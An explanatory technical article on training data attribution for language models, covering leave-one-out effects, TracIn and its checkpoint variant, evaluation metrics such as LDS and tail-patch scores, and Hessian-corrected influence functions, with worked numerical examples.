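# Training data attribution for language models: gradient-based and embedding-based methods and the cost of using them at scale

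## What it means to trace an output to training data

Training data attribution means estimating how much each training example contributed to a particular output of a model. For a language model, the examples are documents, such as web pages and articles, and the output is usually generated text. Engineers use attribution to look for mislabelled or maliciously planted examples and to choose better training data. It also comes up in arguments about copyright and paying the people whose writing was used for training.

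*Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides existing methods into two families. Gradient-based methods compare how training on a document and training on the output would each change the model's parameters. Representation-based, or embedding-based, methods turn both texts into vectors and measure how close the vectors are.

### How a language model learns a fact

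A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model's parameters, which are the numbers that determine those probabilities. Large models have billions of parameters.

Take the unfinished sentence "Marie Curie was born in" and the completion "Warsaw", treated here as a single token. The next-token loss on the completion is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to "Warsaw". At p = 0.5 the loss is 0.69, at p = 0.9 it is 0.11, and a model that was certain of the answer would have a loss of zero. For a whole document d of T tokens, the training loss is the average over all its positions:

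L(d) = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

The gradient of this loss is a vector with one entry per parameter. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter rose slightly. A gradient descent step moves the parameters a short distance the other way:

new parameters = old parameters − η × gradient

Here η is the step size. In practice, each step uses the average gradient of a batch of documents, and training takes a very large number of steps. Engineers save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, along the way.

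The query is the output that someone wants to explain, here the prompt "Marie Curie was born in" together with the completion "Warsaw". Its loss usually includes only the completion, since the user supplied the prompt. A false completion, such as "Kraków", works equally well in a query and may be more interesting to trace.

### Three questions under one name

Someone who asks which training documents the output "Warsaw" came from may mean any of three things, and the literature does not always distinguish them.

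One is removal. If the developer had left a document out and trained the model again from the start, how much worse would the model be at producing "Warsaw"? This is the leave-one-out effect, which Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, trace back to work on regression from 1982. They define it as a difference of two losses on the query q:

leave-one-out effect of d = L(q) after training without d − L(q) after training on everything

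A positive value means that the document helped.

Another way to trace an output is to credit each document for its effect on the query's loss during the training run that actually took place. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) do this in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*. Each time the model takes a step on a document, that document is credited with the amount by which the step lowered the query's loss. The credit is negative if the loss rose. Documents with positive credit are called proponents, and those with negative credit are called opponents. If each step uses a single document, the credits of all documents add up exactly to the total fall in the query's loss over training, a property that leave-one-out effects lack. Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, call this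 a credit-assignment question rather than a counterfactual one.

The last is content. Supporting documents state that Curie was born in Warsaw, or say something from which it follows, and finding them requires no model. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, point out that two research communities use the word "attribution" for different things. They call a source corroborative if it supports the output and contributive if it influenced the model. A biography published after training ended can corroborate "Warsaw" but cannot have contributed to the output. The vocabulary remains unsettled. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, reserve "attribution" for finding documents that entail a fact and use "influence" for effects on the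 model.

Different definitions of attribution can give very different answers for duplicated documents. Suppose that four pages in a corpus contain the same short text about Curie's birth, that the model reads them at widely separated points in training, and that nothing else in the corpus affects the query. The query's loss starts at 4.0. The first copy lowers it by 2.5, the second by 1.0, the third by 0.3 and the fourth by 0.1, leaving a final loss of 0.1. If the model is retrained without one of the copies, the other three lower the loss to 0.2, so each copy has a leave-one-out effect of only 0.1.

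| Page | Leave-one-out effect | Credit during training | States the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| First copy | 0.1 | 2.5 | yes |
| Second copy | 0.1 | 1.0 | yes |
| Third copy | 0.1 | 0.3 | yes |
| Fourth copy | 0.1 | 0.1 | yes |
| All four as a group | 3.9 | 3.9 | yes |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate Garima and colleagues' objection to leave-one-out, that deleting one copy probably changes nothing even though the copies together matter a great deal. Such repetition is common. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same example and notes that a pretraining corpus may state Curie's birthplace in dozens of differently worded articles.

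Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measured the effect directly in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*. They took 1,500 question-and-answer records, of which 1,000 were unique and 500 were near-copies in groups of five, and fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model 1,000 times, each time on a random half of the records. For each record, they compared the loss of the models that had trained on it with the loss of those that had not. The average difference was 1.410 for unique records and 0.495, about a third as large, for records with near-copies. The models reproduced the answers of the near-copied records far more closely, with an average text-overlap score of 0.363, compared with 0.070 for unique records. Removing an individual record therefore mattered least for the texts the models had learned best. The mechanism should carry over to pretraining, but the factor of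 three should not be assumed to, because the experiment used fine-tuning on a small dataset and measured each record's effect on itself.

The credit a document receives during training depends on when it appears. In the table, the first of several identical copies receives 25 times as much credit as the last. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, study a narrower kind of removal, in which a document is left out of the one step that used it and the rest of the run is unchanged. Their analysis implies that an early document loses influence on the final model when similar documents follow it, because the later ones teach the same thing. So the copy with the most credit may well be the one whose removal later training would most fully make up for.

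The mismatch can occur without duplicates. Chang and colleagues found that many of the documents with the highest influence scores for factual queries did not state the fact. These documents seemed to strengthen the model's priors about common names and entities, or about the type of relation in the query. For "Warsaw", such a document could be a page about another Pole's birthplace. Conversely, a page that states the fact clearly adds nothing if the model had already learned it.

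### Why the answers are estimates

The direct way to measure leave-one-out effects is to retrain the model without each document in turn. For n documents this takes n + 1 training runs, including one on the full set. Developers can rarely afford to pretrain a model twice. English C4, the web corpus on which Chang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model, has 365 million documents, so measuring every effect would take 365 million additional pretraining runs.

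Even that would not be enough, because training is random. Two runs on identical data, with different starting parameters or a different document order, end with different losses on the query, and this variation can easily exceed the effect of one document. Averaging over repeated runs reduces the noise, but the number of runs needed grows with the inverse square of the error allowed, as Hammoudeh and Lowd note, so halving the error takes four times as many runs. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) shows the problem with a small network trained on a standard regression dataset. Whichever example the experimenters removed, repeated runs gave almost the same spread of outputs. An estimator could predict the differences between the averages, but these were tiny and took a very large number of runs to see.

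Meeus and colleagues used a version of a design that needs fewer training runs. A few thousand models are trained on random subsets of the data. Then, for each document, the average loss of the models trained on it is compared with that of the models that were not. Every run therefore provides information about every document. Hammoudeh and Lowd report a case with 2,000 models for ImageNet, a large image collection. This works for small models, but pretraining a large language model 2,000 times is as infeasible as doing it 365 million times.

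Every practical method estimates influence from one trained model or a handful of checkpoints. Gradient-based methods use the local behaviour of the loss to infer how retraining on different data would have changed the output. Some of them assume that the loss is convex, shaped roughly like a single bowl, and that training has reached its minimum. Deep networks generally violate both assumptions. Embedding-based methods assume that the documents close to the output in some vector space are the ones that influenced it. Neither approach guarantees a good ranking of documents by influence, which is why much of the literature is about how to check these rankings.

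### Four ways to grade a ranking

Four measures recur, and they do not all test the same thing.

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) defines the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which measures how well attribution scores predict the results of retraining on subsets of the training data. Researchers draw random subsets of equal size and train a model on each. They predict each model's performance on the query by adding up the attribution scores of the documents in its subset. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between the predicted and measured performance. It is 1 if the two orderings agree completely and around 0 if they are unrelated.

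As a small example, let a method give four documents the scores A = 5, B = 3, C = 1 and D = 0, where a higher score means more help with the query. Four subsets of two documents each give:

| Subset | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Measured query loss | Measured rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 8 | 1 | 0.9 | 2 |
| A, C | 6 | 2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| B, D | 3 | 3 | 1.4 | 3 |
| C, D | 1 | 4 | 2.0 | 4 |

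The ranks differ by 1, 1, 0 and 0. Spearman's formula is 1 − 6Σδ²/(m(m² − 1)), where δ is the difference in rank and m is the number of subsets, so the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Real evaluations use more subsets and average the correlation over many queries. Park and colleagues suggest 100 to 500 models. Sun and colleagues use 100 and report the correlation multiplied by 100.

The LDS takes so much compute that it is practical only for small models or for fine-tuning. It also assumes that documents contribute independently, because it adds up their scores. The four Curie pages violate this assumption. The first one a model trains on adds 2.5 and a second adds 1.0, so no fixed score per page can represent their effect.

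The tail-patch score is a substitute for retraining when retraining isn't feasible. Chang and colleagues start from the final checkpoint, train for one more step on a single retrieved document using the pretraining settings, and record the change in the probability of the query's completion. They average this change over the top ten documents for each query and then over all queries. The score measures the effect of training on the document again now, which can differ from its effect during the original training. For example, if the model already gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.98, no document can score above 0.02, including the one from which the model learned the fact. Researchers have done little so far to check the score against the effect of actually removing documents. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) uses a version of the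 score as its main measure and validates it by retraining from scratch, but only on four test samples.

Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) and recall at 10 are search-engine measures that test only whether a method finds supporting documents. MRR is the average, over all queries, of 1 divided by the rank of the first supporting document. For three queries where those ranks are 1, 4 and 20, MRR is (1 + 0.25 + 0.05)/3 = 0.43. A method can therefore score well on MRR by ranking one supporting document first, even if nothing below it is useful.

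Chang and colleagues define recall at 10 as the share of queries with at least one supporting document among the first ten results, which is two out of three in the same example. *DataDignity* (2026) uses the same definition. Akyürek and colleagues appear to use the term more strictly, for the share of all supporting documents that reach the top ten. In their synthetic test, almost every document in the top ten was a supporting one, yet recall at 10 was about 8%, which makes sense only if dozens of other supporting documents fell outside the top ten. Recall figures from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

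Both measures also require deciding which documents support a fact. For web text, Chang and colleagues used a second language model to classify passages as supporting a fact or not. When they checked 100 accepted and 100 rejected passages by hand, they found that 13% of the accepted passages did not support the fact and 11% of the rejected ones did.

### A pair of vectors and a dot product

For all their differences, nearly all the methods have the same final step. They turn the document into a vector, turn the query into a vector of the same length, multiply the two entry by entry and add up the products:

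score(d, q) = v(d) · v(q)

The result, a dot product, is large when the two vectors are long and point in similar directions. If a method first scales every vector to length one, the dot product depends only on direction and equals the cosine similarity.

The methods differ in how they compute the vector v. Gradient-based methods use the gradient of the loss, often corrected and compressed. If the gradients for a document and a query point the same way, a step that improves the model on the document also improves it on the query. Embedding-based methods take v from the model's internal activations as it processes the text, or from a separate model built for comparing texts.

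Even word matching fits the scheme. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, wrote 12 methods in this form, including one based on BM25, a standard search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. Their BM25 vector for a text is the list of its BM25 scores against the training documents. Across seven fine-tuned models and five tasks, methods that used the same kind of information ranked the training data in moderately similar ways. Agreement between methods that used different kinds was low and varied with the task, so the choice of vector strongly affects which documents rank highest.

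## TracIn: adding up gradient products over training

TracIn (from "tracing gradient descent influence") estimates how much each training example lowered the loss on a query during the run that produced the model. Garima and colleagues introduced it in 2020, and later papers usually cite it as Pruthi et al. Its formula is among the simplest of the gradient-based methods. It needs saved checkpoints and gradients, but not second derivatives or retraining.

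### From loss drops to gradient products

Let θₜ stand for the model's parameters before step t, and suppose for now that each step uses a single document. The idealized score of a document d for a query q is the credit during training described earlier, summed over all the steps that used d:

TracInIdeal(d, q) = Σ [L(q, θₜ) − L(q, θₜ₊₁)], over steps t that used d

A short lemma shows why these scores add up to the total fall in the query's loss. Every step belongs to exactly one document, so adding the documents' scores means adding the falls at every step:

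[L(q, θ₀) − L(q, θ₁)] + [L(q, θ₁) − L(q, θ₂)] + … + [L(q, θ_T₋₁) − L(q, θ_T)] = L(q, θ₀) − L(q, θ_T)

Each intermediate loss appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so these terms cancel and only the first and last losses remain. Garima and colleagues compare this to the fundamental theorem of calculus, which gives the difference between a function's values at two points by adding up its slopes along the path between them.

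The idealized score is impractical because it requires the query's loss before and after every step. A developer would have to choose the queries before training began. TracIn instead estimates each fall from gradients, using a first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces the loss near the current parameters with a straight-line approximation:

L(q, θₜ₊₁) ≈ L(q, θₜ) + ∇L(q, θₜ) · (θₜ₊₁ − θₜ)

Here ∇L(q, θₜ) is the gradient of the query's loss at θₜ. If step t was a plain gradient descent step on d with learning rate ηₜ (the step size), the parameters moved by

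θₜ₊₁ − θₜ = −ηₜ ∇L(d, θₜ)

Substituting this into the expansion gives the estimated fall in the query's loss:

L(q, θₜ) − L(q, θₜ₊₁) ≈ ηₜ ∇L(q, θₜ) · ∇L(d, θₜ)

The TracIn score is the sum of these products over all the steps that used d. A training example with a positive score is a proponent, and one with a negative score is an opponent.

### How the error grows with the step

We can test the approximation on a model with two weights that predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its loss is half the squared error, so the gradient is (prediction − y) times x. The weights start at (0, 0). The training example is x = (1, 2) with y = 1, and the query is x = (2, 1) with y = 1.

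Both predictions start at 0 and both losses at 0.5. The gradient is (−1, −2) for the training example and (−2, −1) for the query. Their dot product is 2 + 2 = 4, so TracIn estimates that one training step lowers the query's loss by 4η.

The actual step moves the weights to (η, 2η). The query's prediction becomes 4η and its loss ½(4η − 1)², so the true drop is

0.5 − ½(4η − 1)² = 4η − 8η²

| Learning rate | Estimated drop | True drop | Error |
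|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.0392 | 0.0008 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |

The error is 8η², so a step ten times as long makes the error a hundred times as large. For other smooth losses, the error for a short step also grows roughly with the square of its length, and it is larger where the query's loss curves more sharply. At a learning rate of 0.5, the step moves the prediction from 0 past the target of 1 to 2, which leaves the loss unchanged. The estimated drop is 2.0, four times the query's initial loss.

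### Batches and checkpoints

In practice each step uses a batch of documents, and the idealized score does not extend to batches. The query's loss falls once for the whole batch, with no obvious way to divide the fall among its members. Dividing it equally, as Hammoudeh and Lowd point out, would give the same credit to documents that helped and documents that hurt. The first-order estimate avoids this problem because the batch gradient is an average of the documents' own gradients. With b documents in a batch, each one receives its own share:

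TracIn(d, q) = Σ (ηₜ / b) ∇L(q, θₜ) · ∇L(d, θₜ), over steps t whose batch contained d

This still requires the parameters at every step that used d, and developers save only occasional checkpoints. Garima and colleagues therefore proposed a version called TracInCP, which uses k saved checkpoints θ₁ … θₖ:

TracInCP(d, q) = Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇L(q, θᵢ) · ∇L(d, θᵢ), for i = 1 … k

The formula assumes that training uses each example exactly once between one checkpoint and the next. It also uses the parameters at the next checkpoint in place of those at the step when the example was used. Papers that report results for "TracIn" often use this version.

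TracInCP ignores the order in which the model saw the data. Two identical pages have identical gradients at every checkpoint, so they get the same score. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, step-by-step TracIn can give them scores that differ by several orders of magnitude. Garima and colleagues consider ignoring the order an improvement in one sense, since another run would visit the examples in a different order.

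TracInCP can also score a document that was never in the training set. The score estimates how much training on that document at each checkpoint would have helped.

### The original tests

In 2020, Garima and colleagues tested the method mainly on image classifiers that were small even then. One was a ResNet-56 with about 0.85 million parameters, trained on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes. They gave 10% of the training images the highest-scoring incorrect label from a model trained on the correct labels. Training on the corrupted labels lowered test accuracy from 93.4% to 87.0%.

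They then scored every training image against itself, using only the network's last layer and every thirtieth checkpoint, and ranked the images by this "self-influence". The first 20% of the ranking contained over 80% of the mislabelled images. Two other methods found under 50% at the same point: influence functions, which estimate the effect of removing an example, and representer points, which split a prediction into contributions from training examples at the last layer.

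This result is useful for data cleaning but is a limited test of attribution. When the document and the query are the same example, the dot product is the squared length of one gradient. The ranking therefore shows that mislabelled images had unusually large gradients, but not that TracIn can match an image to the other images it affected.

Garima and colleagues also tested the Taylor approximation on a network with 240,000 parameters, trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST. They compared the estimated and actual changes in loss at every step for 100 test images and found a correlation of 0.978. In their MNIST experiments, they had lowered the learning rate and enlarged the batches to reduce noise, and a low learning rate makes a first-order approximation more accurate. Chang and colleagues later studied a language model with 8 billion parameters, more than 30,000 times as many.

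Garima and colleagues also applied TracIn to a text classifier trained on 560,000 Wikipedia abstracts. For an article on Manuel Azaña, a Spanish prime minister, the top opponents were three entries labelled "artist" whose text also mentioned politics, including one on a pop singer and politician. Such entries plausibly taught the classifier to associate political words with artists. The researchers first had to filter out training examples that the model misclassified, because those examples had such large gradients that they appeared as strong proponents or opponents of many unrelated queries.

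### How language-model training strains the assumptions

TracIn's derivation assumes small steps. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested how the learning rate affects a related method, SGD-influence, which estimates the single-step removal effect that Wang and colleagues study. They compared its estimates with reruns of training. With a version adapted to the optimizer, the rank correlation on the language model GPT-2 was 0.84 at a learning rate of 0.00001 and 0.73 at 0.0001. On a small image network, it fell from 0.79 to 0.09 as the rate rose from 0.00001 to 0.001.

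The error in SGD-influence also grows with the number of steps remaining. TracIn avoids this only because it does not follow a change through later steps.

The assumption of plain gradient descent is a more serious problem, because developers almost always train language models with Adam or its variant AdamW. These optimizers keep a running average of recent gradients and divide each parameter's entry by a running measure of how large that parameter's gradients have been. So a step does not move the parameters along the batch's gradient, and some of a document's effect on the parameters comes in later steps. Garima and colleagues acknowledged that other optimizers would change the derivation, but expected the checkpoint formula to stay the same.

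Deng and colleagues found that the mismatch makes SGD-influence, which relies on the same assumption, less accurate. For GPT-2 trained with AdamW, the plain-gradient-descent formula had a rank correlation of 0.37 to 0.48 with the reruns, depending on the learning rate, while a formula that follows AdamW reached 0.73 to 0.84. For Llama 3.2-1B, which has about a billion parameters, the plain formula had a correlation of 0.16 to 0.33 and the AdamW formula 0.28 to 0.67. These figures do not measure TracIn, but they are a reason to doubt that its formula can ignore the optimizer. *LESS* (2024), a method for choosing fine-tuning data, uses an Adam version of the gradient product, which generally matched or beat the plain version.

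TracInCP assumes that the model visits each example once between checkpoints. This suits a model that makes many passes over its data, with a checkpoint after each pass, but large language models often make only one. If a developer saves ten checkpoints during that pass, the model trains on a given page about Marie Curie in only one of the ten intervals, yet TracInCP adds up ten products for it. Nine of these correspond to visits that never happened, and some may come from checkpoints saved before the model had trained on the page. The scores then no longer approximate a division of the total fall in loss. A developer with the training log could keep only the product from the first checkpoint after the model trained on the page, but the score would again depend on the order of the data.

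TracInCP also assumes a constant learning rate between checkpoints, whereas language-model training usually raises the rate at the start and then lowers it gradually. This is probably the least harmful approximation. On CIFAR-10, Garima and colleagues got similar results when they ignored the learning rate and weighted all checkpoints equally.

Finally, TracIn may use very few checkpoints. Each one requires a gradient for every document, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of checkpoints. Isonuma and Titov (2024), in *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models*, note that people often use only the last checkpoint, a method known as GradDot. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) does this to save computation. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that using only selected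 checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate.

Documents' gradients can instead be recorded during training. *Traceprop* (2026) keeps compressed versions of the gradients that the training loop already computes, so each document's gradient comes from the step when the model trained on it. But TracIn also needs the query's gradient at that step, and the query is usually unknown until after training.

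### Saturation and the choice of checkpoints

Once a model has learned an example well, the gradient for that example tends to be small, an effect called saturation. For a next-token prediction, the derivative of the loss with respect to the correct token's logit (its raw score before the model converts scores to probabilities) is −(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives that token. If the correct token is "Warsaw" and the model gives it a probability of 0.01, the derivative has size 0.99. At a probability of 0.98, the size is only 0.02, about fifty times smaller, and the gradient that flows back from that position to the parameters tends to shrink with it.

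At any one checkpoint, small document gradients change the ranking, while a small query gradient does not, because it scales every document's score by the same factor. A page's gradient is an average over all its tokens, so once the model predicts "Warsaw" confidently, that word contributes almost nothing. The page's score then depends mainly on words the model still predicts poorly, which may have nothing to do with Curie's birthplace.

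The two-weight model shows how misleading the final checkpoint can be. Suppose it trains on its single example ten times at a learning rate of 0.1. The query's loss falls from 0.5 to 0.02, and the example causes all of that 0.48 drop. Adding up the gradient products at the ten steps gives 0.59, which is too high but of the right order. At the final weights, however, the dot product between the example's gradient and the query's has shrunk from 4 to 0.0008.

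The example x = (2, 0) with y = 2 was not in the model's training data. Its dot product with the query at the final weights is about 1.3, more than 1,600 times as large. A small enough step on this new example would help the query more. At a learning rate of 0.01, the step would lower the query's loss from 0.020 to 0.009, but the example had no effect on the weights the model already has.

Hammoudeh and Lowd call this bias a "low-loss penalty". Training examples that the model predicts confidently look uninfluential, and misclassified or unusual ones can look influential for nearly every query. Using earlier checkpoints reduces the problem, because TracIn can then measure a document's gradient before the model has finished learning its content.

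Garima and colleagues recommend choosing checkpoints from periods when the loss falls steadily, with more where it falls faster, and avoiding the erratic start of training and the flat end. On MNIST, scores from a checkpoint midway through training agreed better with step-by-step TracIn than scores from the last checkpoint. On CIFAR-10, the 30th checkpoint picked out more mislabelled deer and frogs, while the 150th picked out more mislabelled trucks, probably because the network learned the classes at different times.

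The advice to skip the beginning may not suit language models. Wang and colleagues trained Pythia-410M, a 410-million-parameter model, on 1% of a large text corpus called the Pile and estimated how much each batch affected the final model. Influence was high very briefly at the start, stayed low for a long time, then rose gradually towards the end. Selecting better data during the initial period alone, less than 4% of training, gave about half the benefit of selecting it throughout. They estimated the effect of removing data from one step, which differs from the credit TracIn assigns, but their results suggest that an early checkpoint can contain information that later ones lack.

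### Duplicates and the effect of removal

Garima and colleagues argue that credit along the training path handles copies better than leave-one-out effects do, and the two-weight model can illustrate this with numbers. Suppose its training set is two copies of the example x = (1, 2), y = 1, and it takes one step on each at a learning rate of 0.1. The query's loss falls from 0.5 to 0.18 after the first step and to 0.08 after the second.

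| Measure | First copy | Second copy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idealized credit | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| TracIn, gradients at each step | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| TracInCP, a checkpoint after each step | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Leave-one-out effect | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Together the copies lowered the loss by 0.42. Their idealized credits add up to that amount, but their leave-one-out effects add up to less than half of it. TracInCP gives the copies equal credit, which seems fair for identical texts, but its total is too low here because it uses gradients computed after each step.

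TracIn's credit does not predict what removing an example would do. The first copy has a credit of 0.32, but removing it would raise the query's loss by only 0.10, because training on the second copy would make up the difference. A developer deciding whether to delete a page needs the 0.10 figure, and TracIn's estimate is more than three times as large.

*Tracing Privacy Leakage of Language Models to Training Data* (2024) splits an example's effect on the final parameters into the direct effect of the steps that used the example and the indirect effect through every later step, which starts from different parameters as a result. TracIn includes only the direct effect. Computing the indirect effect would require the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, at each step. When later documents repeat an earlier one, the indirect effect can cancel much of the direct effect.

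Even without that part, a small change brings the formula closer to the removal question. Hammoudeh and Lowd show that a simplified version of HyDRA, a method for estimating leave-one-out effects, is almost identical to TracIn. Both take the document's gradient from the step that used it, but HyDRA always takes the query's gradient from the end of training. For the first copy in the example, this gives 0.16, much closer to the true 0.10 than TracIn's 0.40.

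Isonuma and Titov compared TracIn with actually removing training data. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter version of T5 on four small datasets at once, then retrained it without each dataset in turn for the same number of steps. In one of their two experiments, the test questions asked which number comes after a given number. Two of the datasets taught this task, one with answers in digits, like the test, and one with answers in words. The other two taught an unrelated task.

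Both experiments had only four datasets to rank, and the one with the same task and answer format as the test mattered most. TracIn ranked it second, behind the dataset with the same task but a different format, and ranked both above the irrelevant datasets. Using only the final checkpoint gave worse rankings, and in one experiment it put the most important dataset third.

### Which layers to use

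To save computation, researchers often take gradients for only some of a model's layers. Garima and colleagues used just the last layer for CIFAR-10 and for their text classifier. For a fully connected last layer, the dot product of two gradients splits into two factors:

score = (output error on q · output error on d) × (activations for q · activations for d)

Here the activations are the layer's inputs, which summarize each text or image, and the output error is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. Last-layer TracIn therefore measures how similar two summaries are, weighted by how wrong the model is on each example and in what way, so it takes little compute. However, it ignores how the earlier layers changed.

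Yeh, Taly and colleagues argue in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022) that the last layer is a poor choice for computing influence. They describe a "cancellation effect", in which many training examples have large gradients for the same weights but push them in opposing directions. These weights barely move, yet they add large positive and negative amounts to the influence scores. The paper measures the effect by dividing the total length of all the examples' gradients, weighted by the learning rate, by the distance the weights travelled. In a small news classifier, this ratio was 2,966 for the last layer and 1,863 for the first. Gradients in the last layer also distinguished less between examples, with an average cosine similarity of 0.23 between different examples' gradients, against 0.035 in the first layer.

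They therefore applied TracIn to the word-embedding layer, which stores a vector for each word or token. A text has nonzero gradients only for the words it contains, so the score is a sum over the words that the document and the query share. The score still reflects context, because the gradients pass back through all the higher layers. The gradients for the word "not" had a dot product of 0.34 between "I do not like him" and "I do not like to read", but −0.05 between the first sentence and one that used "not only". All texts share start and end markers, which allow some comparison even when two texts have no ordinary words in common.

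Yeh and colleagues tested the method by removing a prediction's top proponents and retraining. They fine-tuned a small BERT model on 50,000 comments to detect toxic language. For each of 40 test comments, they deleted between 10 and 100 top proponents and averaged the results of ten retraining runs for each number deleted. Deleting the proponents chosen by the word-embedding version lowered the model's score for the correct class by 0.100 on average. The drop was 0.013 for the last-layer version and 0.067 for a baseline that replaced the similarity of activations with word overlap. This is much better evidence than the mislabelling test, because it measures whether the chosen examples affected predictions on other examples. But it comes from classifiers, and Yeh and colleagues caution that their finding about the last layer may not hold for models that generate text.

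Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, dispute both the recommendation and the explanation. They fine-tuned four language models on eight language-understanding datasets with added noise, deleted the 30% of examples that each method scored as least influential, and retrained. They repeated each test with ten random seeds. The embedding layer did have the least cancellation, but a layer's cancellation ratio was almost uncorrelated with the accuracy of the retrained model.

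TracIn worked best with the embedding layer on RoBERTa-Large, the smallest of the four models. On the larger models, early and middle attention layers generally did better. For Mistral 7B, the largest model, the best layers gave accuracy 10 to 15% higher than the worst. On Llama 3.2-1B, no layer or influence method outperformed deleting examples at random.

The last layer's poor results may also depend on how the scores are combined. Vitel and Chhabra replaced the usual average over validation examples with a vote, in which each validation example counts against the training examples that seem to help it least. On Mistral 7B, this moved last-layer TracIn from twelfth place to joint first among the combinations of method and layer. However, they were looking for examples that harm a model across a whole task, so their ranking of layers and the benefit of voting may not carry over to tracing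 a single output.

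## Correcting gradient scores for curvature, optimizer and document length

TracIn treats every direction in parameter space alike. But the rest of the training data constrains some directions more than others, so two documents with equally long gradients can change the model by very different amounts. Influence functions correct for this with the Hessian of the training loss, which measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s and 1980s to study how single observations affect a regression. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted them to modern machine learning.

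### Reweighting one document

Suppose that the parameters θ̂ minimize R(θ), the average loss over n training documents. Koh and Liang ask how this minimum moves if document d counts slightly more, so that training minimizes R(θ) + εL(d, θ) for a small ε. At the new minimum, θ̂ + Δ, the gradient is zero:

∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε∇L(d, θ̂ + Δ) = 0

For a small shift, ∇R(θ̂ + Δ) is approximately ∇R(θ̂) + HΔ, where H is the Hessian of R at θ̂. The term ∇R(θ̂) is zero because θ̂ was already a minimum. Using the document's gradient at θ̂ instead of θ̂ + Δ adds an error of order ε², which is negligible. This leaves HΔ + ε∇L(d, θ̂) ≈ 0, so

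Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(d, θ̂)

Each document has weight 1/n in the average, so deleting d means setting ε = −1/n. A first-order expansion of the query's loss then gives the estimated leave-one-out effect:

L(q) without d − L(q) with d ≈ (1/n) ∇L(q, θ̂) · H⁻¹ ∇L(d, θ̂)

The factor 1/n is the same for every document, so it does not affect the ranking. The rest is TracIn's product at a single checkpoint, with the inverse Hessian between the two gradients.

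The inverse Hessian can reverse a ranking. For example, suppose a model has two parameters, the query gradient is (1, 1), and the Hessian is diagonal with entries 10 and 1. The inverse Hessian then divides the first entry of a gradient by 10 and leaves the second unchanged.

| Document | Gradient | Raw score | Gradient after correction | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 2 | (0.2, 0) | 0.2 |
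| B | (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) | 1 |

Document A has the larger gradient, but that gradient is for a parameter along which the training loss curves steeply. Changing the parameter would quickly raise the loss on other documents, so the parameter barely moves when A is removed. Koh and Liang call this the other examples' "resistance" to the removal.

"Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions" shows the effect of the inverse Hessian in a logistic regression that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. Pixel values are never negative, so without the inverse Hessian, every training image with the same label as the test image appeared to help. With it, many of those images were estimated to be harmful. In a ten-digit version with 55,000 training images and 7,840 parameters, the estimates closely matched the results of deleting images and retraining.

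Koh and Liang also trained a classifier to predict which of 20,000 diabetic patients would return to hospital. They removed 20 of the 24 children from the data, and three of the remaining four had been readmitted. The model then misjudged many children in the test set. When they traced one of these errors, they found that the four remaining children were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

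### Where the assumptions fail

The derivation is exact only for an infinitesimal change, but deleting a document is a finite one. For instance, if a model predicts the same number w for every example and the loss is half the squared error, the best w is the mean of the training values and the Hessian is 1. For the values 1, 2, 3 and 6, the mean is 3. The formula estimates that deleting the 6 changes w by (3 − 6)/4 = −0.75, but the mean actually falls by 1, to 2.

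In this model the estimate is (n − 1)/n of the true shift, so the error is negligible in a large corpus. For a group of k examples the fraction is (n − k)/n, so removing a fifth of the data makes the estimate a fifth too small. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) added second-order terms for groups, which raised the correlation between estimated and true effects in linear models. Groups of related documents are even harder to estimate because, as Hammoudeh and Lowd note, their joint effect can be much larger than the sum of their individual effects. This is the case for the four Curie pages.

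The other assumptions are that training has reached a true minimum and that the Hessian is positive definite, which means the loss curves upwards in every direction. In practice, developers stop training before the gradient reaches zero, and a large network has many directions in which the loss is flat or curves downwards. If the second curvature in the example were 0.001 instead of 1, document B's score would rise from 1 to 1,000. If it were −0.5, the score would be −2, which would make B an opponent. If it were zero, the Hessian would have no inverse.

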